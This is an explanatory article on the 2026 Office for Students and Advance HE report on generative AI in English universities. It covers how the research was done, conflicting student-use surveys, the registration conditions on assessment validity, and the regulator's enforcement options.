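# "Making AI work for students": the 2026 Office for Students and Advance HE report on AI in English higher education

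## What was published, by whom and why

*Making AI work for students* (2026) is a report on how universities and colleges in England are responding to artificial intelligence, especially generative AI, which is software such as chatbots that produces text, code, images or other content on request. The Office for Students (OfS) and Advance HE published it on 11 November 2026 under the reference OfS 2026.56. The OfS regulates higher education in England, and Advance HE is a charity whose members are universities and colleges. The report draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff between June and September 2026. The OfS published separate guidance on how its rules apply to AI on the same day as the report.

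Much of the difficulty arises because, outside a few professional fields, no national body in England sets or marks university examinations. Each institution (any university, college or other higher education provider on the OfS's register) largely designs and marks its own assessments. When a chatbot can write a good essay, there is no outside examination to expose the problem, so the worth of the degree depends on whether the institution's own assessments still work.

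### How an English degree adds up

An undergraduate degree in England usually takes three years of full-time study. Students take modules, each covering one topic and given its own mark. At the end, the institution combines the marks into a degree classification: a first, an upper second (a "2:1"), a lower second (a "2:2") or a third. At most universities, an average of about 70 per cent earns a first and about 60 per cent an upper second. Many employers ask for at least an upper second.

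The marks come from coursework, examinations or both. Students do coursework, such as essays, laboratory reports or computer code, in their own time over days or weeks, usually unsupervised. In a traditional examination, they work under supervision for a fixed time, and if it is closed-book they may not consult notes or other materials. Generative AI affects coursework much more, because a student at home can have a chatbot do the whole task.

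How much that matters depends on what the coursework is for. Each module has learning outcomes, which are statements of what a student should know or be able to do after taking it. An assessment is valid to the degree that it measures the knowledge or skill its designers want it to, and reliable to the degree that it gives consistent results across markers, students and occasions.

In an invented example, a statistics module aims to teach students to choose a suitable test for a set of data and explain the choice. Two students with the same modest understanding each write a report. One works alone and gets 55, while the other pastes the task into a chatbot and gets 71. The assessment is not valid, because the 71 measures what the chatbot can do. It is also unreliable, because it puts two students who know equally little two degree classes apart. Two markers might still agree exactly on both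 marks, which would make the marking look sound.

### The regulator and the charity

Parliament created the OfS through the Higher Education and Research Act 2017. To stay on the OfS's register, an institution must meet the conditions of registration, which are binding rules on matters such as course quality and the standards of awards. The OfS can act against an institution that breaks them, with measures up to fines and the loss of public funding. Under its regulatory framework (Office for Students, 2022), the OfS holds every institution to a minimum baseline of quality. It also has the softer role of sharing evidence and examples of effective practice, which includes publishing a research report on AI.

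The OfS does not write curricula. It must have regard to institutional autonomy, which Part 1 of the Act defines to include the freedom to determine what particular courses contain and how staff teach them. When ministers give the OfS guidance about institutions, it must apply to institutions in general or to a described group of them. The regulator therefore has a strong basis for insisting that assessments measure what students know, but a much weaker one for telling a history department which essays to drop.

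Advance HE has no regulatory powers. It supports teaching, leadership and governance in higher education, and institutions can ignore its advice without penalty. The Office for Students and Advance HE took their usual roles in an earlier consultation. The Office for Students proposed extending its condition on standards to regulate undergraduate degree classifications, and Advance HE published a briefing on what the proposals would mean, including the regulator's power to act where an institution's degree classes did not match recognised standards.

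The OfS explained the collaboration in its launch notice, *OfS collaborates with Advance HE to conduct research* (2026), by pointing to Advance HE's research expertise and its record of helping higher education leaders improve teaching. In the same notice, Advance HE's chief executive, Alistair Jarvis, said that consultation with members had confirmed they wanted both to manage the risks of AI and to benefit from it, and that the evidence would help the charity build guidance and training for them. In its own announcement, Advance HE (2026) stressed the need for a reliable picture of where institutions stood.

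The partnership may have had another reason, which neither organisation gave. Lecturers might speak more freely about an assessment that a chatbot can pass if the regulator, which can fine their employer, is not running the research alone. The partnership also suits the legal position, since the regulator can set out what an assessment has to achieve and the charity can help its members work out how to achieve it.

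### From listening sessions to a joint project

The OfS began gathering views on AI in early 2025, through roundtables, a student event and informal conversations. On 5 June 2025 its director of strategy and delivery, Josh Fleming, set out an initial position in *Embracing innovation in higher education*. He wrote that the OfS regulates by principles and does not require any particular scale or form of AI use. Resisting AI, he argued, would be only a temporary solution and would mean missing large opportunities. Students had asked above all for clear guidance on acceptable use. Institutions worried that uncertainty about how the regulator would react could deter them from making full use of AI.

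Fleming offered institutions eight questions to consider and said they had no definitive answers. Only one mentions assessment, and it is about helping staff "harness the benefits of AI". He named the credibility of assessments and qualifications as a risk, but the piece as a whole encourages experiment. By November 2026 the emphasis had moved, and EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) quoted Fleming calling for "far greater use of AI-free assessment".

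Student behaviour had changed quickly in the meantime. Fleming cited surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, in which the share of students who had used generative AI for assessments rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 88 per cent in 2025. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), an article introducing the report on HEPI's website, gives the 2026 figure as 94 per cent. Kathryn Harrison-Graves is deputy chief executive of Advance HE. These percentages count any use for assessed work, so they do not measure cheating, but they mean that institutions can no longer plan assessments on the assumption that a typical student does not use AI.

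In October 2025 the government published a white paper setting out its policy plans for education and skills after the age of 16. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, quoted its pledge to "support the Office for Students to assess the impact of artificial intelligence". The pledge covered students' use of AI in assessments, and its stated aim was to protect the integrity of assessments and qualifications. The government repeated the pledge in a written answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Higher Education*, and added that institutions are responsible for detecting and preventing the misuse of AI.

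The OfS and Advance HE launched the project on 27 May 2026. Debbie McVitty, editor of the higher education policy site Wonkhe, presents the report as following from the white paper. The OfS did not mention the white paper when it announced the research, and linked it instead to its 2025 to 2030 strategy and to conversations it had been holding since early 2025. The two accounts are compatible, since the OfS was already working on AI before the government made its pledge, and its later project covered much more than whether students' grades could still be trusted.

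### The report, the guidance and the next steps

On its web page *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026), the OfS lists the report, the guidance and its own next steps separately, a distinction that matters to anyone who has to act on them.

The report describes practice and sets out the issues that the OfS and Advance HE think most deserve attention. It contains findings, case studies from institutions, and questions, called prompts, to help an institution review its own approach. It includes some statements about what institutions "should" do, but it is a research report, so an institution whose approach differs from a case study has not broken a rule.

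The Office for Students says it wrote this guidance because research participants wanted more clarity about how the conditions of registration apply to AI. In McVitty's summary, institutions must take steps to ensure that students develop suitable AI literacy, design assessments that confirm students' knowledge and skills, and oversee where staff use AI to give feedback. Only the conditions are binding, so an institution can depart from the guidance if it still meets the condition behind it.

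*Verifiable judgment*, an article published by HEPI, argues that the OfS should go further by making AI assessment policy an auditable condition of registration, because institutions can interpret guidance as they please.

EconoTimes reported that the OfS intends to do more research on AI's effects on higher education. Advance HE plans to open an AI version of its Change Academy, a programme in which member institutions learn from one another while working on their own problems, in early 2027.

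Press coverage did not always make these distinctions. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reported that the new guidance urged universities to consider returning to in-person and closed-book examinations. *The Guardian* went further, reporting that the OfS said institutions should return to "traditional exams". Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, checked that against the report and found the word "traditional" only once, in a short reference to the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments, which are held under controlled conditions that keep AI out. Melbourne's list includes practical options as well as closed-book examinations. Rust's reading is more accurate. The regulator wants more assessment without AI, but a presentation or a supervised practical would also count, and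 the report supports some assignments in which students use AI openly.

### What the report covers

The report covers four areas: study and teaching, assessment, AI literacy and skills, and institutional strategy and operations. In May, Advance HE had announced a slightly different list: teaching and learning, academic integrity, access and participation (bringing in and supporting under-represented students), and institutional strategy. The report adds a separate area for AI literacy and drops the one for access and participation, though it still addresses some of those concerns. For example, it finds that AI tools may particularly help students who are disabled or neurodivergent, or whose first language is not English.

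The Office for Students and Advance HE concluded that AI can strengthen or weaken learning depending on how students use it. It may help students who use it to find gaps in their understanding, but it is likely to set back those who hand over the reading, reasoning or writing they would have learned from, a habit known as cognitive offloading.

"Making AI work for students" concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge being tested, and that AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a text came from AI, do not identify its use consistently. It therefore concludes that secure assessment will often be the most effective kind, and that assignments that build AI in need careful design if they are still to measure what students know.

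AI literacy means the knowledge and skills people need to use AI effectively and responsibly in study, work and private life. "Making AI work for students" concludes, in McVitty's summary, that neither students nor staff can use AI well without AI literacy. Fleming and Harrison-Graves report that most of the students in the research thought it essential to life after university and wanted their institutions to teach both general and subject-specific AI skills.

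Individuals can readily use AI to save themselves time, but improving how a whole institution runs depends on planning by its leaders, which is mostly missing. According to Fleming and Harrison-Graves, individual staff members and departments have driven most of the innovation so far, with a few exceptions such as Anglia Ruskin University, which has set up an AI oversight group.

McVitty found these conclusions "fairly obvious", and Fleming and Harrison-Graves concede that much of what they heard echoes existing research. They found the difficult choices facing students and institutions more revealing, such as the pressure some students feel to use AI even when they doubt that it helps them learn. For an institution, the more important novelty is probably that the findings come from the regulator. Times Higher Education noted that the OfS had never before set out approaches to AI in this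 detail, and a vice-chancellor will find its findings harder to dismiss than the same ones in an academic journal. Education leaders are already working hard on AI, most of them with little money and no roadmap, and McVitty also thinks they need to know how to do it more than they need another account of what to do.

The OfS and Advance HE did not cover AI in academic research, such as scientists' use of it in their papers, or the wider question of how AI may shape the future of higher education. Two weeks earlier, the House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) had addressed part of that question by reviewing the arguments over whether degrees will keep their value as AI changes the skills that graduate jobs demand.

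## How the research was done and how far it can be relied on

The OfS and Advance HE did most of their research by talking to people. Between June and September 2026 they held roundtables, workshops, interviews and "listening events", online and in person. The 300 or more participants came from at least 127 institutions, according to McVitty, and included 91 students or student representatives.

When it launched the project, the Office for Students invited people to register their interest in attending the roundtables, so participants put themselves forward. According to the Office for Students' *Roundtables* (2026), the events were open to senior leaders, AI leads, academic staff, students and their representatives. The Office for Students also ran an online survey until 10 July for anyone with an interest in AI's effect on higher education. The survey form, *Artificial intelligence*, was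 a call for evidence rather than an opinion poll, and respondents could skip any of its six themes. The summary of *Making AI work for students* describes "conversations" with the 300, so that number probably excludes the survey responses.

The research involved 300 people across 127 institutions, an average of between two and three people each, and less than one student per institution. The researchers could therefore rarely compare what a university's managers said with what several of its students experienced. The roundtables were over by 20 July and must have mostly taken place after teaching had finished for the year. Students who still came to discuss AI then were probably more interested in it than most.

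### What conversations can and cannot show

Conversations are good for finding problems that a questionnaire would miss because its author hadn't thought to ask about them, such as the pressure some students feel to use AI. Fleming and Harrison-Graves trace this pressure to a shortage of time and a belief that AI is the surest route to a good grade. A few believable accounts are enough to show that the pressure exists and where it comes from.

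The evidence from the 91 students does not show how many students feel pressure to use AI. Even a random sample of that size would give a percentage accurate only to within about ten points either way, and these students were not randomly chosen. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 undergraduates for HEPI, in which 14 per cent said that other students' use of AI made them more likely to use it for their studies. That is not quite the same as feeling pressure, but it gives a rough idea of scale.

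Conversations are also weak evidence of how AI affects learning. One student told the researchers that large language models had improved "my learning in everything significantly", but also admitted to reading summaries instead of whole research papers. That student cannot know how much they would have learned without the summaries. To find out, researchers would have to give the tool to some students but not to a similar group, then test both groups without it.

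The same goes for the case studies. Fleming and Harrison-Graves credit the University of Bath with making its assessments more resilient by requiring each one either to keep AI out or to assume that students will use it. Bath's example shows that a university can adopt such a policy, but finding out whether the policy made the marks more trustworthy would take a comparison with Bath's earlier assessments or with a similar university.

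Some of the report's conclusions have support beyond the conversations, because the OfS and Advance HE also drew on academic and policy literature. The conclusions about whether a chatbot can pass an unsupervised assessment and whether AI detectors work don't depend on who attended the roundtables, since researchers can test both by experiment.

### Who came forward

The roundtable participants were volunteers, so they probably included too many enthusiasts, worriers and AI policy staff, and too few lecturers who think AI is a fad or have no time to think about it. If so, the report is likely to overstate how much the average institution is doing. This would make its finding that institutional planning is patchy more credible, because even the people most involved in the work described gaps.

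The Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA), a charity that reviews quality and standards at institutions, had the same difficulty with *The Perfect Storm* (2026), its July report on AI and assessment. It held three online focus groups in April with 26 students from 18 institutions, and three roundtables in April and May with 74 staff from 54 of its member institutions. All the participants were volunteers, and 19 of the 26 students held representative posts. The QAA acknowledged that participants were likely to be more engaged with the subject than average. Staff described colleagues who ignored AI or actively opposed it, but no participant claimed to oppose it themselves. This gap matters because those colleagues also set and mark assessments.

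Both projects found wide variation between and within institutions, and both found students who did not know what they were allowed to do. These findings may not confirm each other, because both teams listened to volunteers from the same sector within a few months of each other and so may share the same bias.

The agreement is more convincing because the QAA drew on another source, 173 of its own review reports published since 2023, which it searched for references to AI. About one in ten of the 2023 reports mentioned AI, compared with more than half of the 2025 reports. The reviewers' most frequent concern about AI was that schools, modules and individual tutors applied policy inconsistently. Reviewers do not depend on staff volunteering to talk about AI, but these reports covered institutions across the UK and abroad, not only in England.

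The focus groups also help to explain a survey result that seems to contradict the report. The OfS and Advance HE say students are "frequently unclear" about the rules, yet 81 per cent of the undergraduates in HEPI's poll agreed that their institution had a clear policy on AI in assessed work. Students told the QAA that a policy could look clear and still leave them unsure what a particular tutor would accept, so both findings can be true.

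The answers may also depend on who asks the questions. The QAA, which sells support to English institutions, concluded that the sector wanted support and not regulation, while the Office for Students heard the request for clarity that led to its guidance. Each organisation heard a demand for something it supplies, though the two requests are compatible.

Accounts of other people's cheating need even more caution. None of the students in the QAA's focus groups said they had used AI to complete a whole assessment, but several said they knew classmates who had, one supposedly in four minutes. Two students may be describing the same classmate, and the classmate may have been boasting. But few people would confess to misconduct in a focus group, so the lack of confessions is weak evidence that none of these students had done it.

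Students can admit to misusing AI more easily in a questionnaire, but some may still hide it. Gow and Illingworth (2026), in *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…*, gave early results from StudentXGenAI, a large survey of students at UK universities. About 80 per cent agreed that generative AI increased cheating, and a little over 10 per cent admitted using it for all or most assessments even when told not to. By July the published figure was lower. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reported that 5.2 per cent of habitual users used AI against instructions always or most of the time. Several readers commented that students who cheat might also lie in a survey.

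The true amount of cheating probably lies somewhere between what students admit to and what they rumour about others, which is a wide range. The rumours are still useful evidence of what students believe about one another, and this matters because a student who thinks everyone else is cheating has a reason to start.

### Why the surveys disagree about use

HEPI's poll and StudentXGenAI are the two main sources for how many students use AI, and they give very different answers.

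| | HEPI/Kortext | StudentXGenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of survey | December 2025 | September to December 2025 |
| Respondents | 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK | Over 6,500 students at seven universities in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland |
| Recruitment | Through Savanta, a polling company | Through invitations from the universities |
| Users | 95% had used AI that academic year; 94% had used generative AI for assessed work | 70% |
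| Non-users | 5% and 6% | 30% |

A gap of about 25 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Stephenson and Armstrong give a margin of error of roughly three points, though it would be nearer one and a half for a figure as high as 94 per cent. A random sample as large as StudentXGenAI's would have a margin of about one point.

The survey dates do not explain much of the gap either. Gow and Illingworth compared their 70 per cent with the 92 per cent that HEPI had reported for 2025, but the 95 per cent from the same autumn is a fairer comparison and makes the gap slightly bigger. Some first-year students may have answered StudentXGenAI in September and begun using AI before HEPI's poll in December. Stephenson and Armstrong say a third of students arrive without having used it. But if first-years made up a third of respondents, those who arrived without having used AI would be only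 about a ninth of the total, too few to close the gap even if all of them had started using it by December.

*Advance HE spotlights student experiences of GenAI in UK universities* (2026), a post by Student Voice AI, a company that analyses student comments, points out that the early StudentXGenAI results were published without the number of students eligible to answer. Without that number, nobody can work out the response rate, and a low response rate can badly distort the results.

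At a hypothetical university of 1,000 students, 850 use generative AI and 150 do not. If non-users are keener to voice their objections, a survey might draw answers from 85 users and 36 non-users. Non-users would then be 36 of 121 respondents, or 30 per cent, double their true share. The bias could equally run the other way if enthusiasts were more likely to answer.

HEPI's figures are weighted by characteristics such as gender, institution type and year of study, which makes its sample more like the student population. But people also choose whether to answer polling companies, and this weighting cannot correct for any difference in attitudes to AI between those who answer and those who don't. Kortext, the sponsor, has a commercial interest because it sells digital textbooks and study tools to universities. One of the survey questions lists it as an example of an AI tool.

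A gender imbalance among respondents would probably have had little effect on the overall results. In StudentXGenAI, 59 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women called themselves regular users, according to Times Higher Education. If, hypothetically, women had made up 70 per cent of respondents, overall regular use would have been only three percentage points lower than with an even split.

The wording of the questions is probably the biggest reason. HEPI's 95 per cent is the share of students who had used AI for at least one thing on a list that academic year, for any purpose, including hobbies and paid work. The list included Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions, so a student who had used only captions would count.

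The 94 per cent figure comes from a HEPI question about which of nine things students had "ever done" with generative AI when preparing assessed work. The most common was having it explain a concept, at 61 per cent, while only 12 per cent had put AI-generated text straight into their work. A student who had asked a chatbot about a theory just once would therefore count as a user.

Gow and Illingworth, by contrast, report the share of students who use generative AI now. One student told the QAA they had stopped using it because of its environmental impact. That student would correctly be counted as a user in HEPI's 94 per cent and as a non-user in StudentXGenAI's 30 per cent.

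The long list also makes HEPI's trend harder to measure. The 2026 question on assessed work listed two more uses than the 2025 question, including searching the internet, and adding options can only raise the number of students counted as users. Stephenson and Armstrong themselves advise caution when comparing years. Most of the rise since 2024 is surely real, but its exact size is uncertain.

People often drop these distinctions when they quote the figures. Fleming and Harrison-Graves write that 94 per cent of students "use" generative AI to complete assessed work, but the survey question was whether they had ever done so. *The Perfect Storm* gives the 95 per cent as the share using generative AI, although that question covered AI of any kind.

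The higher figure is the safer guide for designing an assessment, because almost every student has tried these tools and could use them again. The 30 per cent matters more when planning a compulsory task that uses AI, since some students will have little practice and some will object.

StudentXGenAI's questionnaire came from an Australian project. According to *Student use of generative AI*, a presentation on that project, the researchers first ran focus groups at each university and then designed a survey based on what they heard. The OfS and Advance HE have done something similar to the focus groups. A national survey based on their conversations could show how common each problem is.

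### How new the findings were

McVitty criticised the conclusions as obvious, not as inaccurate. In its own conversations over several years, Wonkhe had found the same uneven provision and the same anxiety among students about declaring their AI use, so the picture was "very familiar". This is a fair criticism of the report's novelty, but the agreement also makes the findings somewhat easier to believe, though less so if Wonkhe and the researchers spoke to the same sort of volunteer.

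Fleming and Harrison-Graves's point that the difficult choices were the more revealing finding serves as a reply to McVitty, though they were not answering him, since their article came out the same morning. Interviews are well suited to that kind of finding. A percentage cannot convey the position of a student who worries both that AI is weakening their learning and that they will get a lower mark without it.

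Some of the report's findings had already been published. In July the QAA reported that some students felt they had to use AI to keep up with their workload and their classmates. It also found that staff disagreed about how to treat students who refuse to use AI on principle, with some institutions letting them opt out and others requiring everyone to use it. The OfS and Advance HE drew on a larger group of participants than the QAA did, but McVitty thought their examples of practice were "minimal".

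## What the regulator requires and what it can do

An institution's legal duties come from the conditions of registration and apply however good the evidence in *Making AI work for students* is. The revised conditions on quality came into force on 1 May 2022, according to FE News, an education news site. The OfS last updated their text on 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Conditions B1, B2 and B4 matter most for AI but do not mention it. They were written with plagiarism and essay mills (businesses that sell essays to students) in mind, so institutions have to work out how they apply to chatbots.

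### How binding each text is

Only the conditions are binding, but the OfS uses the guidance to explain how it interprets them. An institution that ignores the guidance therefore risks the OfS rejecting its interpretation of the conditions.

McVitty summarises the guidance as things that institutions "must" do, while the Office for Students says it helps institutions "consider how they could" use AI tools, write policies and build their capabilities. Both can be accurate, because the conditions set binding aims but let institutions choose how to meet them.

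Following the guidance may not be enough either. The Office for Students' regulatory framework, *Securing student success* (2022), sets out the conditions alongside examples of practice that "would likely be of concern". For B2 and B4, the OfS warns that heeding these examples does not guarantee compliance. The AI guidance probably works the same way, in which case an institution that acted on every suggestion in it could still be in breach if its assessments did not work.

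### Assessment and awards

Condition B4 of the Office for Students (OfS) requires institutions to assess students effectively, to make each assessment valid and reliable, and to grant credible awards, meaning awards that in the OfS's reasonable opinion reflect students' knowledge and skills. An assessment is valid if it "in fact takes place" in a way that leads students to demonstrate knowledge and skills as its designers intended. Even a well-designed essay question can fail this test if students have a chatbot answer it.

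Effective assessment also means designing assessments to minimise opportunities for academic misconduct and make it easier to detect. Misconduct includes handing in work that is not the student's own. Two of the OfS's examples of likely concern are closely relevant to AI. One is an assessment whose design lets students gain marks for work that is not theirs, and the other is an institution that does not take reasonable steps to detect and prevent misconduct.

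These examples look much more demanding now that chatbots can complete so many unsupervised assessments. The OfS and Advance HE say in the summary of *Making AI work for students* that it is usually impossible to establish conclusively whether a student has followed an institution's AI policy. If detection is rarely conclusive, institutions have to rely on assessment design. Much existing coursework would then be of concern, going by the OfS's own example.

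The word "each" in B4 makes this harder to avoid. An institution may not be able to defend a weak essay assignment by pointing to a supervised examination elsewhere in the course. But it can set work that allows AI, because validity depends on what the designers meant to test. For example, a marketing assignment that tests how well students direct and correct a chatbot may be valid.

B4 also requires an institution's academic regulations to ensure that it assesses students' technical proficiency in English effectively, with exceptions for courses that assess another language and for some cases under equality law. Because a chatbot can turn clumsy English into fluent English, an institution that assesses students only through unsupervised writing may no longer know how well they write, and would need other evidence.

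The OfS also looks at degree results. Suppose the share of firsts in a department rises from 28 to 37 per cent in two years, and all of the increase comes from coursework. The cause might be better teaching or students' more skilful use of AI. Under B4, a rise that the institution cannot explain with evidence is likely to be a concern. Condition B5 adds that students must meet sector-recognised standards before the institution grants the award. These standards are shared descriptions of what a qualification at each level demands.

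### Courses, feedback and support

Condition B1, which covers the academic experience, requires courses to be up to date. This includes taking account of recent developments in the subject, the relevant industry or profession, and teaching. How quickly a course has to change depends on how long a development has existed and how much it matters to the subject. The Office for Students gives the example of an accounting degree, where the tax modules probably need updating more often than those on management accounting. By the same reasoning, a software engineering course that ignored AI coding tools would be much more likely to breach the condition than a medieval history course that ignored chatbots.

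According to McVitty's summary of the guidance, students need general AI literacy and knowledge of AI in their own subject and industry. But B1 limits how much of a course students can hand over to AI. The OfS would likely be concerned about a course that did not require students to develop intellectual skills such as evaluating evidence, making an argument and solving problems. Adding a chatbot to every module could make a course look modern but give students less practice in these skills.

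B1 also covers feedback, which has to be good enough and early enough to support learning. AI might help lecturers return comments sooner, but the guidance requires the institution to oversee its use.

Condition B2 requires institutions to take "all reasonable steps" to provide enough resources and support. The Office for Students says these include help with understanding and avoiding academic misconduct, access to the software a course needs, and staff with the knowledge and skills to teach it. If a course requires students to use a particular AI tool, the institution should normally pay for it where that is a reasonable step, and students should not need a private subscription to get a good mark.

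In deciding what is reasonable under B2, the OfS gives less weight to an institution's finances than to its students' academic needs. This makes B2 harder to meet for institutions with little to spend on AI. It also means that an institution whose students arrive less well prepared may have to do more to help them than a wealthier university with highly qualified entrants.

All these conditions apply to postgraduate research, apprenticeships, single modules and courses overseas, as well as to undergraduates on a main campus. They also apply to a university that awards degrees for courses taught entirely by another college. If both are on the register, both may be responsible, so the university needs to know whether a chatbot can pass the college's assignments.

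### Whether the guidance adds new duties

"Making AI work for students" mostly spells out existing requirements on assessment. Institutions already had to stop students gaining marks for work that was not their own, and under condition B4 it makes little difference whether a chatbot or an essay mill produced that work. The government took the same view before the research had finished, warning in the written answer recorded by Parallel Parliament that institutions could face regulatory action if they fell short in detecting and preventing misconduct, including the misuse of AI. McVitty, who was ambivalent about the report overall, thought it "unarguable" that institutions remain responsible for quality and standards when a new technology arrives.

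AI literacy is the closest thing to a new duty. The OfS can derive it from B1's requirement for up-to-date courses and relevant skills, or from B2's requirement to support students' success after they graduate. This is easy to justify for subjects whose graduates will use AI at work, but harder for a philosophy degree, because B1 requires relevant skills only "as appropriate to the subject matter of the course". A philosophy department could reasonably argue that teaching students to reason well without AI serves them better, although B2 might still oblige its university to offer some general AI training.

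Even where the guidance adds no duty, it changes how an institution can plausibly defend itself. According to McVitty, the guidance assumes that secure assessment is likely to be the most effective way to confirm students' knowledge and skills. An institution that relies mainly on unsupervised essays can still argue that they work, but it should now expect to have to make that argument, and it can no longer claim that it was not warned.

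HEPI's *Verifiable judgment* calls for an auditable condition on AI assessment policy. This would go further, since the OfS could then act against an institution simply for lacking an adequate policy. Checking a policy would also be quicker than checking whether hundreds of assessments are valid. But an institution could satisfy an auditor with a well-written policy while its students kept using chatbots to pass modules. B4 is harder to enforce, but it addresses the actual problem of whether assessments are valid.

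### From a concern to a penalty

The OfS monitors institutions according to risk, so it does not inspect each one on a fixed cycle. A concern might arise from an unusual rise in top grades, a report the institution was required to make, or information from a student or member of staff. The OfS can then raise the matter with the institution, ask it to provide information voluntarily, or use formal powers to investigate. It can take these steps in any order.

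An investigation normally includes a visit and interviews with staff and students. The OfS may carry it out itself or ask another body to gather the evidence. The QAA was the designated body for this work until 2023, when it gave up the role and the OfS took over. The OfS expects to draw on expert academic judgement before it finds a breach of B1 on questions about curriculum and teaching. B4 contains no equivalent commitment, although the OfS can call on experts there too.

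If the OfS believes that an institution is or was in breach, it writes to the institution with a provisional decision, its reasons and its evidence. The institution can respond before the OfS makes a final decision. Fixing the problem in the meantime does not cancel an earlier breach.

Proving a breach of B4 may be easier than proving that a student cheated. In a misconduct case, the institution has to decide who or what wrote a particular essay. The OfS could instead show that the assignment let students gain marks for a chatbot's work, without identifying any student who had done so. For example, it could give the assignment to a chatbot and have the result marked.

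EconoTimes reported that if the OfS finds a breach, its options include extra registration conditions, fines and suspending an institution's access to student support or OfS grant funding. In the most serious cases, the OfS can remove the institution from the register. An extra condition, called a specific condition, applies to one institution only. A hypothetical one might require a university to report every term on its progress in replacing vulnerable coursework. The OfS can also impose a specific condition without finding a breach if it thinks the risk of one has increased.

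Regulations made in 2019 set the maximum fine at 2 per cent of an institution's qualifying income or £500,000, whichever is higher. Qualifying income is broadly what the institution receives in higher education course fees and OfS grants. A university with a qualifying income of £150 million could be fined up to £3 million. The maximum can be a much larger share of income for a small institution. A college with a qualifying income of £8 million could be fined up to £500,000, more than 6 per cent of that income, because 2 per cent would be only £160,000.

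Losing access to student support could cost a university far more than a fine. Most English undergraduates borrow their tuition fees from the government, which pays the money directly to the institution. If £110 million of the invented university's income came through these loans, even a partial suspension of access could cost it many times the maximum fine. Students might have to find another way to pay or study elsewhere.

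A breach can also count against an institution when it applies for new powers to award degrees or for the right to call itself a university. It can affect the institution's grants and its rating in the Teaching Excellence Framework (TEF), the OfS's scheme for rating the quality of education. The rating may soon matter more, because the OfS is consulting on a revised TEF that, according to the Wonkhe podcast *AI and assessment, TEF* (2026), would restrict the growth of institutions that receive only Bronze ratings.

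The OfS cannot go straight to the harshest measure without good reason. Under Part 1 of the Higher Education and Research Act, it must have regard to the principles that regulation should be proportionate and targeted only at cases where action is needed. A university that had identified its own weak assessments and was halfway through replacing them would have a good argument against a large fine.

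### The records an institution needs

The Office for Students (OfS) expects institutions to keep students' assessed work for five years after the end date of a course. They should remove personal data where possible, but the OfS must still be able to see which pieces of work came from the same student. If records are missing, the OfS may draw negative conclusions about whether the institution complied. Institutions asked for more detail, and the OfS worked with a group of sector representatives on further guidance, as FE News reported in *OfS issues further guidance on retaining students’ assessed work*.

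An archive of essays shows what students handed in but not how they produced it, so an institution that wants to show its assessments are sound despite AI will need other records too. Apart from the assessed work, the records below are inferred from the conditions, not taken from an official checklist.

| Condition | What the OfS might want to know | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| B4 | Do marks reflect students' own knowledge and skills? | Assessed work; results of trying assignments on current AI tools; reasons for choosing each format; misconduct cases |
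| B4 and B5 | Why have degree results changed? | Yearly analysis of grades; comparison of supervised and unsupervised marks; studies made before any change to the rules |
| B1 | Is the course up to date? | Dates of course reviews; evidence of how the profession uses AI; decisions on what to change and when |
| B2 | Do students have enough support? | AI instructions for each assessment; how staff explained them; staff training; access to software; minutes of committees with student members |

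The OfS gives more weight to an explanation for rising grades if the evidence for it was recorded before the regulator took an interest. Plans to update a course are also less likely to reassure the OfS if the institution made them only after questions began.

The OfS is likely to be concerned if an institution changes its assessments in response to AI without rigorous evidence and evaluation beforehand. For example, a department that hurriedly replaces essays with presentations may solve its AI problem but find that average marks rise by eight points. If it had piloted the new format with a few groups, it would know whether the format or the students' knowledge explained the rise.

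### How students' unions can use the guidance

A students' union is a student-led body that represents an institution's students. On the day the guidance came out, Wonkhe's *OfS has handed SUs a rulebook for challenging how universities handle AI* (2026) set out paragraphs that unions could put to their universities. Despite the word "rulebook" in the title, the guidance is not binding, so a union will usually have a stronger case if it also cites the condition.

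Condition B2 is probably the most useful for this purpose. It requires institutions to give students regular opportunities to shape their courses, including as committee members. The Office for Students would likely be concerned if students had no effective part in the committees responsible for teaching and academic governance. A students' union can therefore insist on taking part when a university writes its AI policy.

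B2 also gives unions a way to challenge unclear rules. Wonkhe's *You can't hold me to rules you never explained* criticises the OfS for leaving the boundaries of misconduct vague, since it refers to "other forms" without saying what they are. The institution still has to help students understand and avoid misconduct. In a hypothetical case, a union checks 40 modules for AI instructions and finds that 15 have none. It could take the list to the teaching committee, cite B2 and ask for a date by which every module will have clear instructions. A survey like this would take a few volunteers an afternoon, and the university would find it difficult to dismiss.

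If the university did nothing, the union could pass its evidence to the OfS. The regulator would not settle an individual student's dispute, which is the job of the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). In its *Casework note* on AI, the OIA reported that it had so far received few AI complaints, almost all from students who had faced misconduct procedures.

The conditions will not support every change students might ask for. Under B2, changes made in response to student feedback must maintain academic rigour, so a department that replaced its examination with a take-home essay at the students' union's urging could face a regulatory problem. Students who do their own work stand to benefit from B4, and their union could reasonably cite it when asking for more secure assessment.

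### How hard the OfS is likely to press

On 11 November, Fleming of the OfS called for "far greater use of AI-free assessment". But in an article the same day, he and Harrison-Graves warned that "heavy-handed intervention could constrain innovation" and said that institutions and academics are best placed to decide how to respond to AI in their own circumstances.

The two statements are consistent if the first describes what the OfS wants and the second describes how it hopes to get it. The OfS also has a legal reason to favour persuasion, since institutional autonomy makes it hard for the regulator to dictate how institutions assess their students.

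A fine for a single essay assignment that is vulnerable to AI seems very unlikely. If such assignments are as common as the report suggests, fining institutions for them would mean acting against much of the sector, which would be hard to reconcile with targeting only the cases that need action. The OfS is more likely to pursue an institution with several warning signs, such as a sharp rise in firsts, heavy reliance on unsupervised coursework and no evidence that anyone has checked whether AI can do that coursework.

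The OfS's planned further research may show whether institutions have acted on the guidance. If most have, its light-touch approach will look sensible. If they have not, the OfS could become stricter using its existing powers, without writing a new condition.

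## Finding out which assessments AI can complete

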